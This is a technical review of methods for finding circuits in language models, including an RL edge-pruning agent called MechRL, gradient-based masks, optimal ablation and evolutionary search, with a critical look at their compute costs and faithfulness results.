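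An ordinary network with 3,000 outputs, one per edge, would fit this problem poorly. The 500th edge in the IOI candidate set is unrelated to the 500th in the greater-than set, and a candidate set of a different size would need a different output layer.

Khadka instead applies the same small network to each edge separately, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of edges. The network takes an edge's 16 features and its entry in the mask, and returns a vector of 128 numbers. Another small network does the same for each component, using its 7 features and the share of its edges still present.

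The network then pools these vectors to give the agent an overview. It takes the mean and maximum of each of the 128 numbers over all the edges, does the same over the components, adds the six global features, and compresses everything into one context vector. Pooling always produces the same number of values, and the order of the edges doesn't affect them.

Four output heads, unrelated to attention heads, use these vectors:

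1. The type head uses the context to give probabilities to stopping, to each of the four batch sizes and to cutting a component.
2. The edge head scores every remaining edge from its own vector and the context.
3. The node head scores every component in the same way.
4. The value head estimates the future reward from the context alone, as the critic that PPO needs.

If the agent chooses to cut a batch of edges, it picks them one at a time and re-scores the remaining edges after each pick. The probability of a batch is the probability of its size times the probability of each pick given the earlier ones. For a batch of three, this might be 0.2 × 0.010 × 0.012 × 0.015, or about 4 in 10 million.

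PPO stops reinforcing an action once its probability has risen by 20%, and large cuts reach this limit sooner because their probabilities are products of more factors. If every factor rises by 1%, the probability of a single-edge cut rises by about 2%. A 30-edge cut has 31 factors, so its probability rises by about 36% and passes the limit. The policy can therefore learn much less about large cuts than about small ones from each batch of data.

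Khadka re-scores the edges to help the agent avoid cutting two edges that matter only together. But the program doesn't run GPT-2 between picks, so re-scoring adds no new evidence about the model. It computes each edge's vector once and updates only the pooled context. If edges A and B are backups for each other and the agent picks A, B's score can change only through that context. The context's mean covers thousands of edges, so removing one barely changes it, and its largest values change only if A held one of them. The context might reflect that the agent has picked a certain kind of edge, but it can hardly indicate that B is now essential.

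Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, show why the connections between edges matter. Take two edges that enter the same component, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in its input when each is patched. Their interaction is the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate effects. For small changes, it is approximately

Δ₁ᵀ *Q* Δ₂,

where *Q* is the matrix of second derivatives of the task metric with respect to the component's input. Unless this term is zero, separate scores for the two edges can't give the right answer for both.

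Tan and colleagues built a reusable circuit finder that passes information between connected edges. They trained it on small artificial transformers with known circuits, using the correct edges as labels instead of a reward. On 16 held-out combinations of model and task, its median AUC for identifying the correct edges was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version that passed no information between edges. The gain is modest, and these models are much simpler than GPT-2 small. Still, MechRL's network has no connections for passing information between edges, and adding them would let removing one edge directly affect another's score.

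### Training on twelve behaviours at once

Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours, which are four variants each of IOI, greater-than and docstring. The IOI variants change the opening, the connecting words or the scenario. The greater-than variants use different phrases for a span of years, such as "lasted from" or "took place between". The docstring variants change the form of the function and its documentation. Each variant has twenty pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The variants test whether the policy can handle different wordings of a task, but it learns from only three kinds of task.

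Each episode used one of the twelve variants. Training ran for 1,200 rounds of 512 actions, about 614,000 in total, and did not change GPT-2 small.

Training one network on several tasks can be difficult because a change that helps with one task may hurt another. Raising the probability of cutting edges from late MLPs might help on IOI, for example, but ruin greater-than circuits. Khadka used a method called PCGrad to reduce such conflicts. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two tasks' gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. PCGrad then removes the conflicting part of each:

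*g*ᵢ ← *g*ᵢ − (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ / ‖*g*ⱼ‖²) *g*ⱼ.

Suppose the network has two weights, and the gradients that would improve tasks 1 and 2 are (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. PCGrad changes the first to (2, 2) and the second to (−0.4, 1.2), making each perpendicular to the other task's original gradient. The sum of the original gradients is (2, 2), which to a first approximation improves task 1 by 8 units and does not change task 2. The sum of the adjusted gradients is (1.6, 3.2), which improves task 1 by 8 and task 2 by 1.6.

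With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each task's gradient with the others in random order and changes it only when they conflict. Yu and colleagues argue that conflicts do the most harm when one gradient is much larger than the other and the objective curves sharply. On a set of multi-task reinforcement-learning problems, PCGrad improved performance by more than 30 percentage points.

Other researchers are less sure why PCGrad works. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, so it is hard to say what it converges to. According to *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), PCGrad amounts to reweighting the tasks at every step, with partly random weights when there are more than two tasks. Khadka doesn't report a run without PCGrad, so its contribution to MechRL is unclear.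 A round of 512 actions is also equivalent to fewer than four full-length episodes. Unless the program collects many partial episodes in parallel, most rounds will include only a few of the twelve variants, and PCGrad can resolve conflicts only among those.

### Induction and the limits of the candidate set

Induction was one of the two training tasks in the first version of MechRL, but Khadka left it out of the second. The candidate set had to grow to about 16,000 edges, half of the graph, before it contained a faithful circuit, and that was too many for the agent to handle. Even if the agent used all 150 actions to cut edges in batches of 30, it would remove only 4,500. It would have to cut whole components to remove more.

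Khadka concludes that the induction circuit in GPT-2 small is diffuse, meaning spread over many edges. That may be right, since ablating the five recognised induction heads doesn't eliminate induction. But the need for 16,000 candidates shows only that some necessary edges rank very low in EAP-IG's list. A circuit of 500 edges would need just as large a candidate set if one essential edge ranked 16,000th. The ranking could therefore be partly responsible for the failure, and the agent can't correct the ranking.

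To remove the dependence on EAP-IG, Khadka proposes training another network to predict how a cut will change faithfulness. The agent could then simulate long sequences of cuts without running GPT-2 each time, and perhaps search all 32,000 edges. Nobody has tested this for MechRL, and the predictions would have to be very accurate, because an error of 0.01 in faithfulness changes the current reward as much as removing 150 edges. A search that tries many simulated cuts would also tend to choose those whose damage the network underestimates. Interactions between backup components are an obvious source of such errors. Khadka's stated reason for using a candidate set is the number of possible actions, which faster evaluation wouldn't reduce.

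## How well the edge-removing agent does

Khadka built the second version of MechRL to find out whether circuit discovery can be amortised, meaning that a search trained once on some behaviours can be reused on others. After training on variants of IOI, greater-than and docstring, the policy had to find circuits for seven behaviours it had never seen:

- **Gendered pronoun:** "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" (he)
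- **Subject–verb agreement:** "The author near the cars" (is)
- **Acronyms:** "The Federal Reserve Board (FR" (B)
- **Simple syllogism:** "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is" (true)
- **Opposite syllogism:** "Statement A and B are opposite. A is true. B is" (false)
- **Country–capital:** "The capital of France is" (Paris)
- **Multiple choice:** a question with lettered options, where the model has to name a letter

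Researchers had already published circuits for all of these in GPT-2 small except country–capital.

### Transfer to the seven behaviours

Khadka tested the policy in two ways. In the first test, Khadka froze the policy, ran the agent a few times on each behaviour, and kept the most faithful circuit. In the second, which Khadka calls a warm start, the policy trained on the new behaviour for 80 more rounds and then ran again. The results for five of the behaviours are below. The ceiling is the faithfulness of all 3,000 candidate edges together.

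| Behaviour | Ceiling | Frozen: faithfulness | Frozen: edges | Warm start: faithfulness | Warm start: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 1.00 | 0.997 | 628 | 0.995 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 0.93 | 0.826 | 1,175 | 0.920 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 0.92 | 0.847 | 779 | 0.943 | 700 |
| Country–capital | 0.92 | 0.843 | 753 | 0.892 | 650 |
| Multiple choice | 0.95 | 0.874 | 819 | 0.933 | 700 |

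For subject–verb agreement, the warm start cut the circuit from 480 edges to 440, with a final faithfulness of 0.937. For acronyms, it cut the circuit from 491 edges to 445, with a final faithfulness of 0.957.

The frozen policy clearly transfers to some extent, since it discards 60% to 85% of the candidate edges on behaviours it has never seen and keeps most of the faithfulness. But on four of the five behaviours in the table it falls 0.07 to 0.10 short of its target, the ceiling, and its reward suffers. For the simple syllogism, the frozen circuit earns 0.61 for its size and loses 0.52 for missing the target, a total of 0.09. Leaving all 3,000 edges in place would have earned 0. After the warm start the total is 0.85. (Khadka picked the frozen circuit for its faithfulness, so another run may have earned more.)

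Khadka attributes most of the improvement from the warm start to cleaner selection, because the circuits shrink by only 8% to 15% on tasks other than the simple syllogism and gendered pronoun tasks.

### Training from scratch

A warm start could also work well because the new behaviours are easy to learn. To check, Khadka trained a fresh policy on each of the seven behaviours, with the same reward, candidates and settings, for 200 rounds instead of 80. The fresh policy began by keeping most of the candidate set and pruned it slowly. Its final circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times larger than the warm-started ones, with a median of 1.65, and generally no more faithful. Both policies reached high faithfulness within a few dozen rounds, but Khadka points out that this means little because almost any large enough subset of the candidates is faithful.

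So the policy did carry something over from its first training, but it may not have been much of a skill. A fresh policy has to learn that large cuts are worthwhile and that edges near the bottom of the ranking are usually safe to remove. Both lessons hold for nearly every behaviour, and a programmer could replace them with a rule that sorts the edges by attribution score and cuts from the bottom. The trained policy is only interesting if it outperforms that rule.

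### What the agent adds to its ranking

Khadka made this comparison on ten behaviours, the seven new ones and one each for IOI, greater-than and docstring. Each agent circuit with *k* edges was compared with the *k* candidate edges that had the highest absolute EAP-IG scores. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was subject–verb agreement, where the agent's circuit was less faithful with the frozen policy but more faithful with the warm start. The agent's advantage was largest for behaviours that seem to be spread over many edges, where the gradient scores are least reliable.

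The edges the agent keeps also differ a lot from the top-ranked ones. For a circuit of *k* edges, between 30% and 50% fell outside the top *k* in the ranking. Picking edges at random would have given a higher share, 1 − *k*/3000, which is 63% for the agent's IOI circuit of 1,123 edges and 85% for its greater-than circuit of 464.

Khadka then deleted the low-ranked edges from each circuit, and faithfulness fell on nine of the ten behaviours. But deleting a third or more of a heavily pruned circuit will usually do damage, whichever edges are removed, so the comparison at equal size is a better test. For example, if the agent keeps 464 edges and 40% of them, about 186, rank below the cutoff, its circuit is the 464 top-ranked edges with 186 of them replaced by lower-ranked ones. Any difference in faithfulness between the two circuits is the effect of that replacement.

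The agent had some advantages over the ranking. It could observe the faithfulness score during its runs, while EAP-IG ranked the edges by the task's own metric instead for all but one behaviour. The agent's circuit was the best of several attempts, while the ranking produced only one circuit. The ranking's top *k* edges can also include dead ends.

The greedy version of EAP-IG avoids dead ends, but on the docstring task it still needed 2,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.90, while the agent reached 0.89 with 725. This difference is the best evidence that the policy learned something the attribution scores don't contain.

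### Comparison with ACDC and EAP-IG

Khadka also compared the policy with searches that start afresh for every behaviour. ACDC ran with three thresholds (0.001, 0.003 and 0.01), and Khadka took the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.9. For greedy EAP-IG, Khadka likewise looked for the smallest size that reached 0.9, up to 3,000 edges. The policy made 17 runs per behaviour, in a procedure that Khadka calls best-of-sixteen. These are the results for five of the ten behaviours, with faithfulness in brackets:

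| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC passes | EAP-IG edges | Policy edges | Policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) | 2,528 |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 19,940 | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) | 2,448 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 7,682 | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 (0.92) | 2,446, plus about 41,000 for the warm start |
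| Country–capital | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) | 2,364, plus about 41,000 for the warm start |

The EAP-IG column has no passes because choosing edges from existing scores takes none, and computing the scores takes very few.

ACDC found smaller circuits than the policy on nine of the ten behaviours, and EAP-IG needs almost no compute. Khadka describes the policy as a middle option that uses less compute than ACDC and finds smaller circuits than EAP-IG on most behaviours.

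This description still overstates the agent's performance on the seven new behaviours. Khadka writes that the circuits for these behaviours in this comparison come from the frozen policy with no search per behaviour, but the sizes and scores are those of the warm-started policy. A warm start takes 80 rounds of 512 actions, or about 41,000 passes, which is more than twice as many as ACDC used for any one behaviour. When these passes are counted, ACDC both used fewer passes and found a smaller circuit on six of the seven.

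On the nine behaviours where ACDC reached 0.9, the policy's circuits had a median of 4.3 times as many edges as ACDC's. Part of this gap arises because Khadka trained the policy to match each behaviour's ceiling, not to stop at 0.9, and the policy's IOI circuit was noticeably more faithful than ACDC's. But on docstring, the simple syllogism and multiple choice, ACDC's circuits were both smaller and slightly more faithful.

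If each action takes one pass, the policy's average of 2,475 passes over 17 runs works out to about 146 actions per run, so the agent rarely stopped much before the 150-action limit. Its circuits may be large partly because it ran out of actions. Running the same policy with a limit of 300 would be an easy way to test this.

Country–capital is the only behaviour on which ACDC failed to reach 0.9. The policy also fell short, but at 0.892 it came much closer. ACDC's failure shows only that its threshold of 0.001 was too high for this behaviour. The graph contains the whole model, which is perfectly faithful, so with a threshold close enough to zero ACDC would make almost no harmful cuts and end up with a large, faithful circuit. Khadka is therefore wrong to conclude that even an edge-by-edge search can't capture some behaviours within this graph.

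### How many searches would repay the training

Khadka claims no saving in total compute, but the figures allow a rough estimate of when one would appear. (The arithmetic here is not Khadka's.) Training took about 614,000 passes. ACDC averaged 8,262 passes over the ten behaviours and the policy 2,475, so each use of the frozen policy saves about 5,800. Training would pay for itself after

614,000 / 5,800 ≈ 106 behaviours.

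If running the policy took no compute, the figure would still be 74. With the warm start, each new behaviour takes about 35,000 more passes than running ACDC, so the warm start never saves compute overall.

This calculation wrongly treats the circuits as interchangeable. ACDC's circuits are several times smaller, and the frozen policy's had a faithfulness below 0.9 on at least four of the seven new behaviours. Anyone who needs a faithfulness of 0.9 would have to search again with another method for those behaviours, which would reduce the savings.

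The comparison with ACDC also favours the policy, because ACDC searched the whole graph while the policy started from 3,000 edges that EAP-IG had already picked out. Syed and colleagues had shown in 2023 that ACDC can start from such a shortlist too. It would then need at most 3,000 passes per threshold, only about 500 more than the policy, so the policy would have to be used on more than 1,000 behaviours to save as much compute as its training used. Khadka did not test this combination, which seems the most natural alternative to MechRL and might well produce smaller circuits with nearly the same amount of compute.

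Against EAP-IG alone, the policy can never save compute, because it has to run EAP-IG first.

### Checks on the circuits

A high faithfulness score doesn't prove that a circuit is the model's real mechanism, and Khadka ran three more checks on the frozen policy's circuits. The circuits did well on all three, but none of these checks is hard for circuits of this size.

**Known components.** For the six behaviours with published circuits, Khadka counted how many of the published heads and MLPs were in the agent's circuit. It contained all of them for four behaviours, 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement and 7 of 8 for acronyms. This count measures recall, the share of known components found, but not precision, the share of the circuit's components that belong there. A circuit containing the entire model would therefore also have perfect recall.

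The circuits here have 480 to 1,175 edges, and each head in GPT-2 small touches between 412 and 434 of the model's 32,491 edges. If one surviving edge is enough for a head to count as recovered, a random set of 480 edges would recover any given head more than 99% of the time. If the head also needed an edge leading out of it, the chance for a head in layer 9 would still be about two in three. So the check is not very informative unless the score for random circuits of the same size is reported beside it.

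**Necessity.** Khadka ablated each circuit and measured the faithfulness of what was left. It fell to between −0.05 and 0.04, about the same as when every edge is cut. The model evidently needs these edges for the task, but it may need them for all other tasks too. Any circuit that includes the main edges out of the first-layer MLP would probably pass this test, since every task Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested depended on them. Ablating the acronym circuit and then testing the model on IOI would help show whether the circuit is specific to its task. Khadka doesn't describe any test of damage to other tasks.

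Khadka's check for "specificity" replaces the circuit with a random one of equal size. The random circuits had a faithfulness of 0.00 for every behaviour, which rules out the unlikely idea that any few hundred edges would do. A random set of 628 edges keeps about 2% of the graph, so a given three-edge route survives intact about 7 times in a million, and almost nothing from the clean prompt can reach the output. The agent's lead over the top-*k* circuits is stronger evidence because they are a far tougher control.

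A more basic problem is that Khadka seems to have scored each circuit on the same prompts used to find it, even though the seven behaviours were new to the policy. Khadka generated twenty pairs of prompts for each behaviour and describes no separate test set, so apparently used the same pairs to rank the edges, compute the reward, choose which run to keep and produce the final score. The warm start makes this worse, with some 41,000 evaluations on one behaviour. An edge could survive all of them just because it helps with a few particular names or countries.

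*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* avoids this by extracting circuits from one set of prompts and measuring them on another. Khadka could do the same, since the prompts come from templates and another twenty pairs would take only moments to generate.

Choosing the best of sixteen runs by the same score that is then reported also inflates the result. The frozen-policy results have a milder version of this problem, because Khadka kept the most faithful of a few runs. The results table gives one figure per behaviour, with no spread across repeated training runs. Reinforcement learning results often vary a good deal between runs, so small differences, such as 0.92 against 0.93 for the simple syllogism, shouldn't carry much weight.

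### Other searches trained once and reused

In an August 2026 survey of related work, Tan and colleagues describe several recent methods that learn to find circuits. Of these, only MechRL trains a policy with rewards. The others learn from labelled circuits or by gradient descent, and their results give some idea of how well reuse works without reinforcement learning.

Tan and colleagues' own method, the graph network trained on labelled circuits, is the closest to MechRL in purpose. They trained it on 25 combinations of model and task and kept closely related programs out of the test set. On a new combination, it needs about as many passes through the model as EAP, plus one run of the graph network, so using it takes much less compute than using MechRL's policy.

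Its median AUC of 0.946 sounds excellent, but is less impressive once someone has to pick an actual circuit. When Tan and colleagues allowed each method no more edges than the true circuit has, these were the medians:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| Graph network without connections between edges | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 |
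| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 |

A high AUC can be misleading for any circuit search because true edges are rare. For example, if 15 of a graph's 262 edges belong to the circuit, an AUC of 0.946 means that a true edge outranks a false one 94.6% of the time. On average, 13 of the 247 false edges still rank above each true edge, which is almost as many edges as the whole circuit contains.

The connections between edges also look more valuable in the table than the small difference in AUC suggested, because removing them lowers recall by about a third. Adding such connections to MechRL's policy is probably the first thing to try in a third version. Still, a network trained on correct answers did not beat EAP at picking out the circuit, even on models far simpler than GPT-2 small.

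Another kind of reuse is to transfer circuits from one model to another. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) start with an importance score for each component of a small model. They multiply these scores by a learned matrix to predict scores for a larger model's components, then convert each prediction into a number between 0 and 1. That number sets where the component's activation lies between its corrupted value (0) and its clean value (1). Training doesn't require a correct circuit for the larger model, because it adjusts the matrix to keep that model's output close to normal while keeping the average of these numbers low.

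The method worked best going from the 1-billion- to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. When Shao and colleagues trained the matrix on five tasks and tested it on a sixth, the average CPR was 0.44, compared with 0.38 for attribution run directly on the larger model and 0.25 for a random matrix. It is surprising that the method beat direct attribution, though direct attribution itself scored not far above random. Some of the gain does not come from the small model's circuit. On IOI, scrambling the small model's scores lowered the CPR only from 0.31 to 0.28, although on subtraction it fell from 0.49 to 0.25, the random level. Results were weaker for larger gaps in model size, and much weaker on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

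Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) make the most ambitious claims, in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. Their program groups a model's features into clusters, and a graph network predicts which clusters contain the circuit. They report circuits for models of up to 70 billion parameters and "transfer" scores of 0.38 to 0.82 between models. Those scores measure how many edges two finished circuits share, so they don't show that a search trained on one model works on another. The network also needs labelled circuits for training, and the method leaves out attention heads, which perform most of the known computation in tasks like IOI. Without the network, the share of accuracy preserved fell by only 0.03 and the search took 30% less time. Uddin and colleagues say that some labels can come from exhaustive search on small models, and they list a four-hour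 exhaustive search of GPT-2 small as a baseline. With a dictionary of 6,144 features, that search can't have tried every possible circuit, so it is unclear what the baseline, or any label made the same way, represents.

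## Learning a mask for one behaviour by gradient descent or evolution

The main alternative to a reusable policy is to search for the best circuit for one behaviour at a time. The program learns a *mask*, a list with one number for each component or edge, where 1 means keep and 0 means ablate. Every edge starts with some probability of being kept, and the program adjusts all the probabilities together until most are close to 0 or 1. An edge's probability can fall close to 0 early on and rise again later, whereas ACDC and Khadka's edge-removing agent can't restore an edge they have removed.

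### Why a yes-or-no choice has no gradient

Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when a number changes slightly. If the program stores a number for each edge and keeps the edge whenever that number is above 0.5, then raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 does not change the loss, so the gradient is zero. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the edge on and makes the loss jump at 0.5, where the gradient is undefined.

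Khadka's agent avoids this problem with the policy-gradient identity, which needs only a score for each choice. Most mask methods use a continuous relaxation instead, which lets an edge be partly on. With a mask value of *m*, the edge carries

*m* × (clean value) + (1 − *m*) × (corrupted value).

The loss now has a slope with respect to *m*, and one backward pass computes the slopes for all the edges at once. The loss also includes a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the mask values, to encourage the removal of edges.

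Take a component that adds up two inputs. Edge A sends 2 on the clean prompt, edge B sends 0.2, and both send 0 on the corrupted prompt. If the damage is the squared change in the sum and λ is 0.1, then

loss = (2.2 − 2*a* − 0.2*b*)² + 0.1(*a* + *b*).

With both mask values at 0.5, the gradient is −4.3 for *a* and −0.34 for *b*, so gradient descent raises both. Once *a* reaches 1, B can reduce the error by at most 0.2. Raising *b* then lowers the damage term at a rate of at most 0.08 but increases the penalty at a rate of 0.1, so gradient descent lowers *b* to 0. The resulting circuit is A alone, with a loss of 0.14, compared with 0.20 for both edges and 4.10 for B alone.

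This approach can leave an edge only partly in the circuit. With a smaller penalty, λ = 0.02, *b* settles at 0.75. Rounding it up does little harm here, but rounding can fail when either edge alone is enough. Suppose the output is *a* + *b*, capped at 1. With both values at 0.5, the output is intact and the penalty is the same as for one whole edge, so the program leaves both values there. Rounding both down destroys the output, and rounding both up keeps an edge the circuit doesn't need.

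### Sampling the mask

Sampling removes the advantage of half-measures. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of keeping A and B, and switch each edge fully on or off at random. The output fails only when both are off, so if a failure costs 1, the expected loss is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + 0.1(*p* + *q*).

The expected loss is 0.35 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.10 when the program always keeps one edge and always drops the other. If *p* starts at 0.92 and *q* at 0.88, gradient descent raises *p* and lowers *q* until only A is left. It would have kept B instead if *q* had started slightly higher than *p*. A learned mask can therefore leave out an edge that works just as well as one it keeps.

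A real model has far too many combinations of edges to compute this expectation exactly, so the program has to sample. But drawing a plain yes or no brings back the original problem of having no gradient. The hard concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2018 for pruning networks, gets round this by drawing a random number *u* between 0 and 1 for each edge and computing

*s* = σ( (θ + log *u* − log(1 − *u*)) / β ),
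*m* = 1.2*s* − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, θ is the number the program learns for the edge, and β is a temperature that controls how often *m* takes in-between values. The randomness comes entirely from *u*, which doesn't depend on θ, so the program can differentiate *m* with respect to θ.

Stretching the value and cutting it off at 0 and 1 often makes *m* exactly 0 or exactly 1. With θ = 0 and β = 2/3, a *u* of 0.1 gives 0, 0.7 gives 0.84, and 0.9 gives 1. The penalty applies to the probability that *m* is above 0, which is σ(θ + β log 11), or 83% in this example. This probability varies smoothly with θ, unlike the number of edges.

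This construction is also called the Gumbel trick, because log *u* − log(1 − *u*) has the same distribution as the difference between two draws of Gumbel noise.

### From weights to edges

Cao, Sanh and Rush used this technique in 2021 for subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over a model's individual weights. Conmy and colleagues later adapted subnetwork probing to mask whole components so that they could compare it with ACDC.

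*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applied masks to edges. It argued that existing methods relied on either inefficient search (ACDC) or inaccurate approximations (EAP). Edge masks need more memory than component masks, because each component needs its own weighted sum of all the earlier outputs. Even so, the largest model tested was CodeLlama-13B, about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The circuits found there matched the full model's performance with less than 0.04% of its edges. On GPT-2 small, the circuits had less than half as many edges as those from earlier methods and were equally faithful.

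### Learning the replacement values too

A mask determines which edges to ablate, but not what to replace them with. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) also learn the replacement. They replace a component's activation with the constant that reduces the model's performance least, averaged over the task's prompts. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean activation.

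Li and Janson argue that ablation can harm a model's performance in two ways. It can delete information the model needs, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call *spoofing*. For example, if a head's activation comes from a prompt about Alice while the rest of the model is processing one about John and Mary, later components may receive a contradictory combination that never occurred in training.

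An optimal constant contains no information about the current prompt, so the deletion is complete. It also never does more damage on average than zero, mean or resample ablation. Resample ablation inserts values drawn without regard to the current prompt, so its expected damage is an average over constants, and no average can be lower than its lowest member. Any extra damage must therefore come from spoofing. (This argument doesn't cover corrupted prompts matched to each clean prompt, because their activations can still carry useful information about it.)

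The difference is large. These are Li and Janson's results for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Compared with | Damage from optimal ablation: median single component | Damage from optimal ablation: best circuits of 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11% | – |
| Mean ablation | 33% | 38% |
| Resample ablation | 18% | 12% |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 89% | 68% |

ACDC and EAP can't easily search with optimal ablation, because the best constants depend on which other edges are ablated, so they would have to relearn the constants for every candidate circuit. A mask method can train the mask and the constants together. Li and Janson use one constant per component, shared by all its ablated edges.

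They also replaced the hard concrete distribution with a simpler one, in a method called uniform gradient sampling. If the current probability of keeping an edge is θ, its mask value is a random number between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ). Otherwise it is exactly 0 or 1, in proportions that keep the average at θ. An edge at θ = 0.5 gets an in-between value 25% of the time, and one at 0.9 only 9% of the time, so the search focuses mostly on undecided edges.

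Only values between 0 and 1 contribute gradients, but the average slope from 0 to 1 equals the difference in loss between having the edge off and on. Averaging therefore avoids the errors that flat regions cause in EAP. EAP-IG also averages along a path, but it changes the whole input at once, whereas here most of the other edges are fully on or off, in combinations close to the program's current candidate circuit.

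On IOI, using matched corrupted prompts for ablation, this search found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220 from the full model. The smallest comparable ACDC circuit had about twice as many edges. Li and Janson got better circuits than ACDC, EAP and a hard concrete mask over edges did at every circuit size, on both IOI and greater-than, with all four types of ablation they tried.

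The hand-built circuits also look much better under optimal ablation. With the best IOI circuit of the same size, ablation does only 29% less damage than with the hand-built one, whereas under the other ablation methods even smaller circuits reduce the damage by 84% to 85%. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the older measurements exaggerated the flaws of the hand-built circuits. That is plausible, but the program also trains the constants for the circuit it is scoring, and constants that repair a mediocre circuit would also narrow the gap between it and the best one. A low loss under optimal ablation shows that the circuit can do the task when the most helpful constants replace the rest of the model, which differs from the conditions in the intact model.

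### Learning every circuit size at once

A sparsity penalty controls the circuit's size only indirectly, so getting circuits of ten sizes means trying different values of λ and training a new mask for each. Arora and colleagues found that this sweep took about 50 times as much compute as their method, Matryoshka Attribution, and still gave worse results. They also cite earlier reports that penalty-based training is unstable and needs a lot of tuning.

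Matryoshka Attribution has no sparsity penalty. It learns one score for each component or edge and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a budget *k* at random, anywhere from 1 to one less than the number of components.
2. Add the same constant to every score and apply the sigmoid function, choosing the constant so that the resulting mask values add up to *k*.
3. Run the model with this mask and adjust the scores to improve performance on the task.

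With scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1, the mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each component's value rises with the budget, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones. The components compete for the limited budget, which replaces the penalty. After training, a researcher can keep the top *k* components for any *k* without training again.

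All the scores start at 0, so every component begins with the same mask value, *k* divided by the number of components. A random budget therefore gives a random point on the straight line between the corrupted and clean activations. Arora and colleagues prove that, on average, one step of plain gradient descent from this start produces the integrated-gradients scores, apart from a constant shift. In later steps, the scores spread out and the activations leave the straight line. The method then increasingly measures each component's effect with the more important components mostly on and the less important ones mostly off, which is much closer to how an actual circuit runs.

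Overshoot accounts for most of the method's lead in CPR on the MIB leaderboard. The method's results on compactness are more modest. It beats integrated gradients in some settings and falls slightly behind in others, depending on whether the circuit consists of edges, heads, neurons or other units. One likely reason is that only about 1% of random budgets are below 1% of the model, so training rarely covers small circuits. When Arora and colleagues drew budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale, their method beat integrated gradients on compactness, but its CPR fell somewhat.

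Its rankings differ from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly for MLPs and are largely similar for attention heads. Some rankings also carry over between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, heads 15.13 and 16.21 rank highly for subtraction, addition and a task about months. This reuses a circuit, rather than a search procedure, between related tasks and requires no extra computation.

### Evolution instead of gradients

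An evolutionary search needs no relaxation because it only scores finished circuits. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) used one on a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a set of data points. The model reads the points and writes a formula one symbol at a time. Each behaviour they studied was the choice of one operator, such as "sin" or "+". They searched among about 117 components, the attention heads and MLPs in the part of the model that reads the data.

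The program PATCHES uses the established algorithm CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws 40 candidates from a bell-shaped probability distribution. Each candidate has one number per component, and any component with a number above 0.5 is ablated. The program scores the 40 resulting circuits, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones, adjusts the distribution's width and shape, and draws again. After 250 rounds, it has tested 10,000 circuits.

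The fitness of a circuit *C*, where lower is better, is

*F*(*C*) = |*C*| + 100 Σᵢ max(0, *T*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ(*C*)),

where |*C*| is the number of components, *S*ᵢ a measure of performance and *T*ᵢ its target. Falling one percentage point short on one measure costs as much as one extra component. With a single target of 0.90, a circuit of 57 components that meets it has a fitness of 57, while a circuit of 50 components that reaches only 0.85 has a fitness of 55 and wins. Like Khadka's reward, this formula gives no credit for exceeding the target and no penalty either.

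The distribution's shape includes a covariance for every pair of components. If two heads are backups for each other, good candidates tend to drop one or the other but not both, and CMA-ES can learn this as a negative correlation, which a mask with separate probabilities can't represent. However, the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of components. There are 6,903 variances and covariances for 117 components, but about 528 million for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, so this version of the algorithm isn't practical for edges.

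van Breda and Acar compared PATCHES with iterative patching, which sweeps through the model, removes any component whose loss does little harm, and repeats until nothing changes. PATCHES found a smaller circuit in 22 of the 24 settings they tried with both methods, with one tie and one circuit that was larger by a single component. The average size was 66 components against 83. This is a real improvement, but it took far more computation. One sweep of iterative patching needs only about 117 tests, so with 10,000 tests one could run it many times in different random orders and keep the smallest result. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the evolutionary algorithm.

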